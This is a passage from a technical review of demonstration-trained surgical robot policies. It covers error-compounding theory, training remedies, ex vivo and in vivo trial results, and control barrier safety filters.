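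The method's two requirements are hard to meet in surgery. First, a half-trained policy has to make mistakes on tissue, which restricts the method to phantoms, organs outside the body and perhaps animals. Second, the expert has to be able to recover from those mistakes. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ can be as large as $T$, in which case the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears. A nicked artery is an example, because the surgeon may stop the bleeding but cannot return the operation to its earlier state.

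### Newer theory, for and against behaviour cloning

The quadratic bound turns out to be partly a product of how people trained and analysed the policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how improbable it considered the expert's action. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

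$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is now reward instead of cost, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the largest possible total reward. The length of the task does not appear. If a run earns one point for a well-placed clip, a longer run is no harder to learn. If every step can earn a point, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly, as with DAgger.

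The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so this probability is the same whichever one controls the robot. The shift to unfamiliar states, which produced the factor $T^2$, therefore does not enter the bound.

The bound assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, but a network that sees only camera images may not be able to represent a surgeon's policy. It also relies on using the same network at every step, which nearly everyone does. If the expert's choices vary at random, as a surgeon's may, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

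A more serious difficulty is that a learner choosing a position in millimetres will disagree slightly with the expert at almost every step, whereas one choosing between clipping and cutting can match the expert exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can grow large. They constructed two systems that settle down if left alone, each with an expert that keeps it stable. The demonstrations move along only one direction, and along that direction the two systems look the same, so the learner cannot use them to determine which system it is controlling. Any smooth policy that matches the demonstrations will amplify errors in the other direction in at least one of the systems. The data have the same gap as in the worked example, but here the learner's own small errors push the system away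 from the demonstrations.

In this construction, the error over $T$ steps grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. At 30 actions a second, 100 steps take 3.3 seconds, and $1.05^T$ reaches about 130. If the system can be unstable without control, the factor is $2^T$, and no learning method that uses only the demonstrations can avoid this growth.

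These are worst cases, and many tasks are easier. Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, and found that error did not grow with the length of the task. But in one simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, the network's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error when controlling the system rose. This should worry anyone who has to approve a policy, because choosing the network that best predicted the expert would have meant choosing a worse controller.

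However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that predicting actions in chunks, as ACT does, also avoids it in systems that settle by themselves. During a chunk the policy does not react to the state, so it cannot amplify its own errors, and they fade if the system is stable. The researchers argue that a low-level controller provides this stability when the policy outputs positions.

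That is encouraging for learned positional controllers, but it applies to the tool's position, not to the gap between the tool and moving tissue. It also may not apply to policies that output changes in position, because an error in one change stays in the tool's position until a later command removes it, as in the worked example. Chunks still delay the response to a push.

| Result | Growth of error with task length | Main assumptions |
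|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, behaviour cloning | Up to $T^2\varepsilon$ | Known error rate on the expert's states; capped cost per step |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | Up to $uT\varepsilon$ | Expert can label the learner's states and recover from its mistakes |
| Foster and colleagues, logarithmic loss | None, or linear | Candidates include the expert's policy; consistent expert; shared network; bounded reward |
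| Simchowitz and colleagues, continuous actions | $1.05^T$ or $2^T$ in the worst case | Unknown dynamics; no practice or questions after the demonstrations |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunks or added noise | No exponential growth | For chunks, a system that settles by itself; for noise, an expert who recovers |

All five results compare the learner with the expert in the same environment that produced the training data. In the worked example, the learner's error on the demonstrations is zero, so Ross and Bagnell's formula gives an extra cost of zero. This is correct as long as nobody pushes the tool. A favourable bound on compounding error is therefore no evidence of how the learner will handle disturbances absent from training.

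### What the recording leaves out

So far the learner has had the same information as the expert, but in surgery it often has less. Suppose a surgeon closes the grasper when they feel the tissue, which happens at a depth of 10 mm in half the recordings and 14 mm in the rest, and the images look alike. Plain behaviour cloning would average the two and close the grasper at 12 mm, either after pressing 2 mm into the tissue or 2 mm short of it. A diffusion policy would choose 10 or 14 mm and be wrong half the time. More recordings of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

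*Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a lack of force readings can affect a learned policy. An operator used a da Vinci Research Kit to grasp and lift a flap of silicone 60 times, as gently as possible, with a force sensor under the silicone. The team trained two ACT policies on these recordings, one with the force readings as an input and one without. Each policy then made 50 attempts on the same silicone and 50 on a sample that looked identical but was almost three times as stiff.

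| | With force input | Without force input |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar silicone | 38 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Success, stiffer silicone | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Mean force, familiar silicone | 0.29 N | 0.47 N |
| Mean force, stiffer silicone | 0.40 N | 0.84 N |
| Mean force in successful runs, familiar silicone | 0.26 N | 0.28 N |
| Mean force in successful runs, stiffer silicone | 0.39 N | 0.42 N |
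| Highest force, either silicone | 7.62 N | 8.68 N |

The difference in success is far too large to be explained by chance in the 50 attempts, although the team trained only one network of each kind. Abdelaal and colleagues say force readings likely help because they show when contact occurs, which is the cue to grasp. Without force readings, a policy may close the gripper before it touches the tissue or keep pressing until the tissue visibly deforms.

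According to the abstract, force input reduced the force on the familiar silicone by 62 per cent, but the averages show a reduction of 38 per cent. The policy without force input used 62 per cent more force than the policy with it. In successful runs the two policies pressed about equally hard, so most of the reduction came from having fewer failed runs. Neither policy avoided high peak forces, whereas the human operator succeeded every time with a mean force of 0.14 N.

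The paper does not report whether the operator could feel the forces, so the operator may have judged contact by eye. The experiment shows that the policy needed the force signal, but not that the operator used it. A sensor cannot be placed under the tissue in a patient, though the team notes that newer robots such as the da Vinci 5 can measure force themselves.

Rare complications are often missing simply because datasets are small. If a complication occurs in one operation in 200, a collection of 34 organs, the size of ImitateCholec, has an 84 per cent chance of containing no example. Even if the complication is recorded, a single demonstration among 1,000 contributes about 0.1 per cent of the training loss, so a policy that gets it completely wrong can still score almost as well as one that gets it right.

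Networks also learn patterns that hold only in the recordings. In a smooth demonstration, each movement closely resembles the one before, so a network that receives the robot's recent motion can predict well by continuing it. After a push, such a policy may continue in the direction of the push. A network can also learn to depend on how the training scene looks. *SurgVIL* increased the number of phantom demonstrations for a needle task from 500 to 1,000. Across three kinds of network, successes on the phantom rose from 48 to 50 out of 60, while successes on pig liver and gallbladder fell from 11 to 5. The fall could be chance, but the extra data did not help on tissue.

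Finally, the recordings do not show which errors would have caused harm. The loss $\|\hat a - a\|^2$ gives the same penalty to a clip 1 mm further along the duct and to a clip 1 mm into the artery. The theoretical bounds have the same limitation, since they cap the penalty for any step at 1. During the *SurgVIL* trials, a person supplied the missing judgement by stopping any run that looked likely to damage tissue and counting it as a failure.

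### Recording the way back

The most direct remedy is to record recoveries. The ImitateCholec collection includes some, and SRT-H also trained its policy on corrections. Starting each recording only after the instrument is out of place keeps the policy from learning to misplace it. In the worked example, the policy is linear, so one recovery from 5 mm is enough to determine $k$. A neural network is generally nonlinear, and a recovery from 5 mm to the left may do little to teach it how to recover from 5 mm to the right, or from the same position with blood on the lens. People also stage the mistakes they expect, whereas DAgger collects the ones the policy actually makes, which is a good reason to prefer it where mistakes can be tolerated.

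Injecting noise while the expert demonstrates produces many small recoveries without anyone having to choose them. The robot executes the expert's action plus a random disturbance, but the dataset records only the expert's action. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable without control, provided that the expert can recover from the noise. In their simulations of a running animal and a humanoid, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger or better, without DAgger's repeated queries to the expert.

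The size of the noise limits what it can teach. If the noise in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the expert's corrections keep the gap within a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}} \approx 1.15\ \text{mm}$$

A 5 mm push is then more than four standard deviations out, where there are almost no data. More noise would cover larger deviations, but nobody would add several millimetres of it to an instrument beside a patient's artery, though it may be acceptable on a phantom. In either case, noise in the commands moves only the tool. It produces no bleeding or torn tissue and adds no force readings.

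### Training on flawed demonstrations

Noise helps only if the recorded action is the right one. When an operator's hand slips, the slip is recorded as if it were correct. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Stabilizer Policy for Automated Surgical Robot Manipulations*, tried to use such recordings without learning the slips. They first train a diffusion policy on clean demonstrations, then mix in the flawed ones. In this second stage, the policy predicts an action for every recorded observation, and the method ignores any example whose recorded action differs from the prediction by more than the batch average. The policy keeps improving during this stage, and so does the filter.

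The team tested this on six simulated da Vinci tasks, using 25 clean demonstrations and 25 in which they shifted a fifth of the actions by a large random amount.

| Training data | Combined success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 clean | 0.66 |
| 25 clean and 25 flawed, unfiltered | 0.58 |
| 25 clean and 25 flawed, filtered once beforehand | 0.71 |
| 25 clean and 25 flawed, filtered during training | 0.80 |
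| 50 clean | 0.84 |

After filtering, the flawed demonstrations were nearly as useful as clean ones. Adding flawed data without a filter worsened performance on two tasks, in one case from 0.76 to 0.10, but improved it on the other four. In the hardest, passing a block between two arms, success rose from 0.17 to 0.52. One plausible explanation is that a slip leaves the tool in an unusual place, and the expert's next actions show how to recover from there.

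The filter removes whatever the current policy would not have predicted. In surgery, that could be a surgeon's sudden response to a bleed as well as a slip, so the training data would lose some of their rarest and most useful moments. Ho and colleagues also gave the policy the exact positions of the objects, and they perturbed the demonstrations rather than the robot as it ran the policy. Their results therefore concern robustness to bad data and do not show how the policy responds when something pushes the robot.

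### Practice in simulation

Reinforcement learning is another way to close the gap in the worked example, because a policy trained in a simulator that pushes the tool off course will learn to bring it back. The designer can also penalize a torn vessel far more than a missed grasp, a difference in severity that demonstrations cannot encode.

The reward must capture everything the expert knew. Suppose the reward in the worked example penalises only the squared gap $x^2$. The best rule is then $a = -x$, which returns the tool to the target in a single step. The expert closed half the gap at each step, perhaps to avoid jerking the tissue, but this reward does not penalise large movements.

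Finding any success by trial and error can also be hard. Ho and colleagues report that two standard reinforcement-learning methods always moved a needle driver to a target but never picked up a needle or transferred a block. A method that used demonstrations to guide its exploration succeeded in 94 per cent of the needle pick-ups and 73 per cent of the block transfers, but only 18 per cent of the transfers between two arms. Whatever the method, a policy trained in simulation learns to recover only from situations the simulator can produce. The simulation-trained grasping policy of Lin and colleagues did worst when its real target moved.

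### Far more data from surgical video

Hospitals record many surgeries on video, but they usually don't record the robot's movements. Two papers from August 2026 try to use this footage.

The *SurgVIL* method estimates the missing movements. Software adjusts a three-dimensional model of the instrument until its rendered image matches each video frame, and the change from one frame to the next becomes the action label. The estimated positions are off by an average of 6.3 mm for a needle driver and 9.5 mm for scissors. These errors are large for a task that needs millimetre precision, but any constant offset cancels because the label is a change in position. Accurate phantom demonstrations also make up half of every training batch, and the loss weights the policy's errors on them twice as heavily as its errors on the video.

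| ACT policy | Phantom data only | Phantom data and video |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, practice pad | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Needle, pig liver and gallbladder | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Needle, chicken with artificial blood | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cutting, gallbladder phantom | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Cutting, pig gallbladder | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Cutting, pig gallbladder with unusual or partly dissected anatomy | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

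In the needle task, adding video raised success on tissue by an average of 16.7 percentage points across three kinds of network. When the team set all the video's actions to zero, the gain was 2.5 points, which indicates that the estimated movements mattered as well as the images.

This is good evidence that video can make a policy less dependent on how its phantom looks. The cutting result is less general than it may seem, because the videos for that task, from ImitateCholec, showed pig gallbladders much like those in the test. Success rates were also well below what a reliable policy would need on every kind of tissue. The team reports no disturbances during the runs, so the trials do not show whether video improves recovery.

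Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical WAM*, use video without estimating any actions. Their network first learns from the video to predict how surgical scenes will develop. It then trains on 10,000 simulated demonstrations with recorded actions, learning to predict the coming images and the robot's next movements together. The robot carries out four of the 16 predicted actions before the network predicts again from new images. Training on video beforehand raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 63.5 to 77.8 per cent, with the largest gains in transferring blocks.

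The size of the gain depends on when training stops. After 80,000 training steps, the network that had learned from video succeeded in 86 per cent of runs and the one that had not in 65.5 per cent. After 120,000 steps, the first had dropped to 34 per cent and the second had risen to 71.5 per cent. With each at its best, the gap was 7 points. Bao and colleagues blame overfitting to the demonstrations. A developer would have to run the policy to catch this, since a network that overfits keeps improving on its training data. These tests, too, included no pushes or moving targets.

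In principle, video could supply some of the missing recoveries. Full recordings of operations include bleeding, slipped clips and how the surgeon responds. Someone would have to find and keep those moments, whereas *SurgVIL* collected short clips of needle pick-up and cutting. The footage would still lack force readings, and it would show surgeons recovering from their own mistakes. A policy that misjudges depth or reaches for the wrong duct gets into positions that surgeons seldom have to escape.

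## What trials of demonstration-trained surgical policies show

The best-known surgical policy trained on demonstrations is SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), which clips and cuts the duct and artery of a pig's gallbladder with a da Vinci Research Kit. Kim and colleagues tested it on eight ex vivo gallbladders outside its training data, and it completed all eight without human help. Other teams have since used far fewer demonstrations and had lower success rates, but some of their tests were closer to the conditions in a patient.

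### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

Before removing a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close the duct that drains it and the artery that supplies it. Hansen and colleagues, who published the recordings behind SRT-H, divide this stage into 17 steps. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on each tube and cuts the tube. Eight of the steps are returns to a home position, one after every clip or cut, for a new clip or a different instrument.

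Kim and colleagues trained SRT-H on about 18,000 demonstrations, though ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* gives the number as over 16,000. The published collection covers 34 organs, an average of about 540 demonstrations per organ, and one research assistant recorded 94 per cent of the demonstrations. To reuse each organ that often, the assistants used clips that could not latch and closed the scissors only partway, saving the real clip or cut for the last repetition. The data therefore contain many approaches to a small number of ducts.

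SRT-H has an upper network that produces instructions in words and a lower network that moves the instruments. The upper network outputs a task instruction, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two sentences the lower network receives. If the clip applier overshoots the duct, the flag should switch on, and the lower network then follows the correction until the flag switches off. The lower network can follow corrections because 28 per cent of the recorded demonstrations are recoveries. During training, the flag was on for recoveries and off for everything else.

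Because the instructions are in plain language, a surgeon can give them too. The Robot Report mentions spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head" and small corrections to an arm's position. The team also fine-tuned the upper network on language corrections, which applies the idea behind DAgger to instructions instead of movements.

Without these corrections, the robot would probably have finished few of the eight operations, though some of the errors may have been harmless. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per operation, or roughly 48 times in the 136 steps of all eight. In the team's videos, the clip applier aims at both tubes at once, or overshoots, and a grasper misses the gallbladder. If errors occur at random at a rate of six per operation, only about one operation in 400 has none.

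With eight successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Counting the steps separately does not lower that limit. With no failures in 136 steps, the upper limit is 2.2 per cent per step, and a policy with that failure rate would fail 31 per cent of 17-step operations.

DOTmed reports that the team also tested the policy with changed starting positions and with dye that resembled blood. The training data contained no dyed tissue, but Kim and colleagues say the policy still performed well. However, dye does not spread as the robot works, and neither did the pool of blood in Lin and colleagues' grasping tests.

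The scene in the recordings was very steady. A third robot arm held the organ upright, a rack supported it from below, and the camera did not move. The assistants had already dissected the tissue to expose both tubes. Cameras on the instruments gave the policy close-up images from other angles, which helped it estimate depth.

A two-level design can be slow if the upper level is a large general-purpose model. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges, with a vision-language model choosing each subtask and the VLA π0 carrying it out. The vision-language model took an average of 8.85 seconds to respond, which is acceptable for counting sponges, but a patient on a ventilator takes almost two breaths in that time. Training on demonstrations alone also left the subtasks brittle, so an operator steered the robot back whenever it began to fail, and the team retrained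 π0 on those corrections.

### Retracting bowel after 120 demonstrations

In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) wanted a policy that needs neither thousands of demonstrations nor cameras on the instruments, which they consider often infeasible in keyhole surgery. Their robot assists a surgeon with a loop of bowel. The surgeon points to a spot with an instrument, the robot grasps the bowel there and waits, the surgeon grasps the other end, and the robot pulls until the bowel is straight and then keeps it taut. The policy's only input is the pair of images from a stereo endoscope. The team left out the joint readings so that errors in them cannot affect the policy.

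They recorded 120 demonstrations on a phantom and trained several policies. Their own is an ACT network with five extra output heads, or experts, one for each phase of the task. A classifier estimates the probability $p_h$ that the task is in phase $h$, and the robot's movement is the weighted average

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{h=1}^{5} p_h\, m_h$$

where $m_h$ is the movement that the expert for phase $h$ proposes. If the classifier is sure that the robot should be holding still, the pulling expert has no influence. If it is evenly split between holding and pulling, and the pulling expert proposes 2 mm, the tool moves 1 mm. An uncertain classifier can therefore make the robot start pulling, slowly, before the surgeon is ready.

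Each policy had 20 runs on the phantom, with different combinations of starting position and grasp point.

| Policy | Reached the spot | Grasped | Retracted | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT with phase experts | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| ACT | 16 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| π0.5, a VLA | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, a smaller VLA | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Rodriguez and colleagues cite the same 17 successes for their Dresden platform, so the two papers are not independent evidence. If the phase experts made no difference, a gap of seven runs between the two ACT versions would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Plain ACT tended to grasp too shallowly, and the tissue slipped out during the pull, which is a plausible explanation for the gap. More data did little to fix this in plain ACT, whose success rate rose only from 45 to 50 per cent when the demonstrations increased from 30 to 120. With the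 same increase, the success rate of the version with phase experts rose from 45 to 85 per cent.

The VLAs failed in different ways. SmolVLA moved erratically, which the team calls dangerous to the target anatomy. π0.5 got the order of the phases wrong and often pulled before it had grasped the tissue.

Mazza and colleagues then ran each policy five times in each of four less familiar conditions: very dim light, artificial fat covering part of the bowel, grasp points on a new segment, and a slightly different camera angle. ACT with phase experts completed 13 of its 20 runs and plain ACT completed 6. The scores are totals across the four conditions, so ACT with phase experts might have failed every run in dim light and only two others, or one or two runs in each condition. Even five successes in five runs would be compatible with a failure rate of 45 per cent in that condition.

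For a different test of camera angles, the team retrained the policy with 50 additional demonstrations from varied viewpoints. It then succeeded in 18 of 22 runs from angles absent from its training data.

The policy trained on the phantom succeeded in 12 of 15 runs on pig bowel outside the body, with no further training. In two of the three failures, the robot grasped two loops of bowel at once and continued the retraction. The policy evidently could not reliably detect the extra loop, and in a patient the robot would have pulled on a loop that the surgeon had not chosen.

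### Following a suture

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* reports the opposite ranking, with a VLA first and ACT last. The task is again an assistant's job, catching the loose thread after each stitch and keeping it taut while a surgeon closes a wound with a running stitch. The team recorded 160 demonstrations, less than an hour in total, on an inexpensive open-source arm with one webcam on the arm and another at the side. In each of the 20 test runs per condition, a person held the thread still above a silicone pad, and the robot had to find and grasp it.

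| Policy | Both cameras | Arm camera only | Side camera only | Both cameras, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75% | 45% | 15% | 50% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Diffusion policy | 65% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| ACT | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10% |

With both cameras and the familiar background, π0 succeeded in only five more runs than ACT, a gap that two equally good policies would show about one time in five. The result with a new background is more convincing. π0 succeeded ten times and ACT twice, and equally good policies would differ by that much only about once in 70 comparisons. All the demonstrations took place on a plain blue drape, and the new-background test exposed the cluttered room behind it. The VLAs had learned from many other scenes before this training, and the team kept their vision networks frozen, which probably preserved what they had learned.

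π0 then worked with a surgeon who was stitching a phantom. It handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly, or 92 per cent, without forcing the surgeon to stop. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one might for a human assistant, so this figure is not comparable with the 75 per cent from the stricter test. The trial consisted of five rounds of five stitches, and only three rounds went through without an interruption. If stitches succeed independently at 92 per cent, a wound that needs 20 of them would close without an interruption about one time in five. Both failures came on the fifth stitch, which may be a coincidence, though by then the surgeon had moved along the wound and the thread was shorter.

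### Why the rankings disagree

Mazza and colleagues attribute the VLAs' failure to too little data for networks of that size. That cannot be the whole explanation, because π0 reached 65 per cent on the suture task with 64 demonstrations, about half as many as the VLAs had for the bowel task. SmolVLA, which was tested in both studies, scored 65 per cent on the suture task and zero on the bowel task.

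The cameras may explain more of the difference between the two studies. When the suture-following team removed the camera on the arm, leaving only a fixed side view, π0's success rate dropped to 15 per cent and SmolVLA's to 10 per cent, while ACT still succeeded in 40 per cent of runs. ACT therefore came first in this study too when the policies had only one viewpoint. The bowel set-up also had one viewpoint, because the two lenses of a stereo endoscope sit side by side. Twenty runs per policy are too few to settle this, since a gap as large as the one between ACT and π0 would arise by chance about one time in six.

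The tasks differ too. When someone holds the thread still, catching it takes one reach and one grasp. The bowel task has five phases in a fixed order, and π0.5 failed largely by getting that order wrong. A single stereo image doesn't show how long the robot has been waiting or whether the surgeon is about to grasp. The phase experts address this problem, and the VLAs had no equivalent.

Mazza and colleagues also replaced the joint readings that the VLAs normally receive with a row of zeros, so that all the policies were compared using the same information. This may have put the VLAs at a disadvantage, because they had learned to use joint readings in their earlier training. A more direct test would be to add a camera and joint readings to the bowel set-up and train the same VLAs again.

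The small networks have an advantage in speed, although neither study demanded much of it. On the bowel task, ACT produced new commands 27 times a second, π0.5 10 times and SmolVLA 3.3 times. A slow network is at no disadvantage when someone holds the thread still, but at 3.3 commands a second, a liver moving at 5 mm a second would travel 1.5 mm between commands.

A success rate may not reflect precision, because a stitch can hold and still be several millimetres from where the surgeon wanted it. Putting a needle through a chosen point allows less error than bringing a gripper to a thread that a surgeon can nudge. *SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for the whole suturing sequence, treats precision as a goal in its own right. Mazza and colleagues cite it as further evidence for compact networks, because ACT had considerably higher success rates there than the VLAs when surgical data were limited.

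### Trials in live animals

Mazza and colleagues also ran their policy during surgery on live pigs. They describe these runs as preliminary and qualitative, and report two successful examples but no success rate. Some attempts failed at the grasp, which they attribute to the policy's poor depth perception. Depth was also the main problem in the suture-following study, where the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it in 20 to 35 per cent of runs, depending on the policy. These errors persisted as the number of demonstrations grew from 32 to 160, so the cause is more likely to be missing information in the images than too few demonstrations.

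*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* is the only one of these studies to report a success count in live animals. Three of four appendix removals succeeded, but with so few animals the true success rate could lie between about 19 and 99 per cent. The robot used live electrosurgery and a diffusion policy trained on 849 demonstrations from four other rabbits. The team recorded the demonstrations with small sensors on a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments.

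Before the animal trial, the team compared 31 designs in a simulator. The designs that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements tended to behave less safely when they controlled the robot, which supports a warning from the theory of imitation learning. The recordings also contained timing errors, with the sensor for instrument depth lagging about a third of a second behind the one for angle. The simulated robot lifted the appendix in 81 per cent of runs when the team corrected the lags, but in only 19 per cent when it did not. The real arm added a further delay of about 290 milliseconds in slow movements.

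### When the picture changes

*Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* contains the most systematic test of a moved camera. An ACT network trained on 80 demonstrations and the policy that learned from a "teacher" in simulation each used a da Vinci Research Kit to place a peg on a pegboard. The team then shifted the camera sideways or turned it, and ran each policy 20 times in every condition.

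| Change to the camera | Simulation-trained policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| 1 cm | 17 of 20 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 3 cm | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| 5 degrees | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 10 degrees | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Across all four changes, the simulation-trained policy succeeded in 52 of 80 runs and ACT in 35, a difference that chance would rarely produce. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation training, because the simulation-trained policy was also given the path to follow and the positions of five points on the instrument, which a person had marked at the start. ACT had to work out from the images both where to go and how to get there.

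The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on varied training data, because the policy's success rate fell to 40 per cent when the camera was turned by 10 degrees, even though the simulator had included turns of up to 10 degrees during training. Including a disturbance in training therefore does not guarantee that the policy can handle it across the whole range. The policy also depended heavily on the marked points. It succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with all five available, but in only 3 of 10 with two hidden. Blood or smoke could easily hide that much of an instrument.

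Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can do as much damage as large ones. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, assuming an attacker with inside knowledge of the policy and access to the video stream. In 620 physical trials, ACT, diffusion and π0 policies tried to remove foam fragments from a phantom or insert a needle into one. Subtly manipulating the images reduced success rates by 61 per cent on average, and some of the harmful changes resembled ordinary variations in lighting.

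Random noise that was also hard to notice had little effect on the foam task, so a developer who tested only with random noise would have judged these policies robust. Jin and colleagues show that an image that looks normal to the supervising surgeon can lead to a large, wrong movement, though nothing suggests that accidents in an operating room often alter images in such harmful ways.

### Physical disturbance and harm to tissue

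| Trial | Demonstrations | Tested on | Completed | What people did during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, gallbladder | About 18,000 | Pig organs, ex vivo | 8 of 8 | No intervention |
| Mazza and colleagues, bowel | 120 | Phantom | 17 of 20 | Pointed to the spot and held the other end |
| Mazza and colleagues, bowel | 120 | Pig bowel, ex vivo | 12 of 15 | The same |
| Suture following, π0 | 160 | Silicone pad | 15 of 20 | Held the thread still |
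| Suture following, π0 with a surgeon | 160 | Silicone pad | 23 of 25 stitches | Stitched, and could nudge the thread |
| Appendix removal | 849 | Live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Selected each phase |
| Peg transfer, ACT | 80 | Pegboard | 19 of 20 | No intervention reported |

None of these trials moved the target by a measured amount while the policy was running. The rabbits' breathing moved their tissue, but without a record of how far and how fast, it is unclear how much motion the policy tolerated or whether it would tolerate a deeper breath. The peg-transfer trial came closest to a measured physical test by shifting the whole workspace sideways between runs, which changes the errors in the robot's cables. A robot that replayed a recorded path succeeded every time with shifts of up to 2 cm and never with shifts of 4 cm or more. The simulation-trained policy still succeeded in 15 of 20 runs at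 4 cm and 11 of 20 at 6 cm. But the board stayed still during each run, so the trial tested only how the policy copes with a constant error.

The trials also provide very little evidence about injury. Mazza and colleagues had two medical students and a surgical resident judge the last image of each run. A run succeeded if both instruments held the bowel and stretched it enough. It would pass even if the robot had pinched the bowel three times before getting a good grip, or pulled hard enough to bruise it. The success rate in the SRT-H trial does not count contacts either, though each of the six corrections per operation may have meant extra contact with a duct or an artery.

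The rabbit team included a form of harm in its scoring, but only in the simulator. A run failed outright if the shaft moved more than 10 mm from its entry point, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor. That limit is generous, since a 10 mm displacement corresponds to a force of about 30 newtons on the wall of Fontúrbel and colleagues' trainer.

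Force is probably the most useful measurement to add. In the silicone experiment of Abdelaal and colleagues, a policy's peak force reached several newtons although its average was well below one, which a success rate would not have shown. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to fit a force sensor between the arm and the instrument on the Dresden platform. If the team also put a motorised stage under the phantom and examined the bowel after each ex vivo run, it could repeat its 20-run comparison and report how much motion each policy tolerated, how hard it pulled and what damage it caused.

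## Safety margins and filters that override a policy

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot, checks each action, and alters any that would move the tool too fast towards a forbidden region, such as an artery. It adds a prohibition that training on demonstrations does not provide. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a filter can supervise a controller of any design and changes a command only as much as safety requires. The filter needs the artery's location but no information about how the policy works, so a developer can prove properties of the filter even if nobody can analyse the policy's network.

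### The barrier condition

Let $h$ be the distance from the tip of a tool to a blood vessel, with negative values for a tip inside the vessel. A filter that waited until $h$ reached zero would have to stop the tool instantly. Marinho, Adorno and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities*, point out that earlier surgical systems did wait for the boundary, which can cause sudden accelerations. A control barrier function slows the tool earlier. In its simplest form the condition is

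$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With $\gamma = 5$ per second, the tool may approach at 50 mm a second from 10 mm away, but only at 10 mm a second from 2 mm away. A tool that always approaches at the permitted speed follows $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

More generally, $h$ can be any smooth function that is positive in the safe set and zero on its edge. It counts as a control barrier function if the robot has, in every safe state, at least one command that satisfies the condition. Suppose the state $x$ changes as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, $f$ the motion without any command and $g$ the effect of the command. The condition then becomes

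$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

This is a linear limit on $u$, so the filter can find the permitted command closest to the policy's command $u_{\text{des}}$ by solving a quadratic program:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above}$$

A computer can do this in milliseconds. If the tool moves exactly as commanded and $h$ is a distance, the filter leaves sideways motion unchanged and caps the speed towards the vessel at $\gamma h$.

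### A margin for disturbances

A real tool does not move exactly as commanded. Suppose the distance changes as

$$\dot{h} = u + d$$

where a negative $u$ is a command to approach and $d$ is a disturbance of at most $D$ in either direction. To keep $\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$ even in the worst case, the filter has to require

$$u \ge -\gamma h + D$$

With $\gamma = 5$ per second and $D = 10$ mm per second, the policy may command an approach speed of up to 40 mm per second when the tool is 10 mm from the vessel. At 2 mm the right-hand side is zero, so the policy may not command any approach. At 1 mm the filter makes the tool retreat at 5 mm per second or more.

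Now let the real disturbance be 15 mm a second towards the vessel, and let the policy keep pressing forward. The distance then follows $\dot{h} = -5h + 10 - 15$, which settles at $h = -1$. The tool comes to rest 1 mm inside the vessel, although the filter has worked exactly as designed. The margin is only as good as $D$. In general, a steady push of size $|d|$ towards the vessel leaves the tool at

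$$h = \frac{D - |d|}{\gamma}$$

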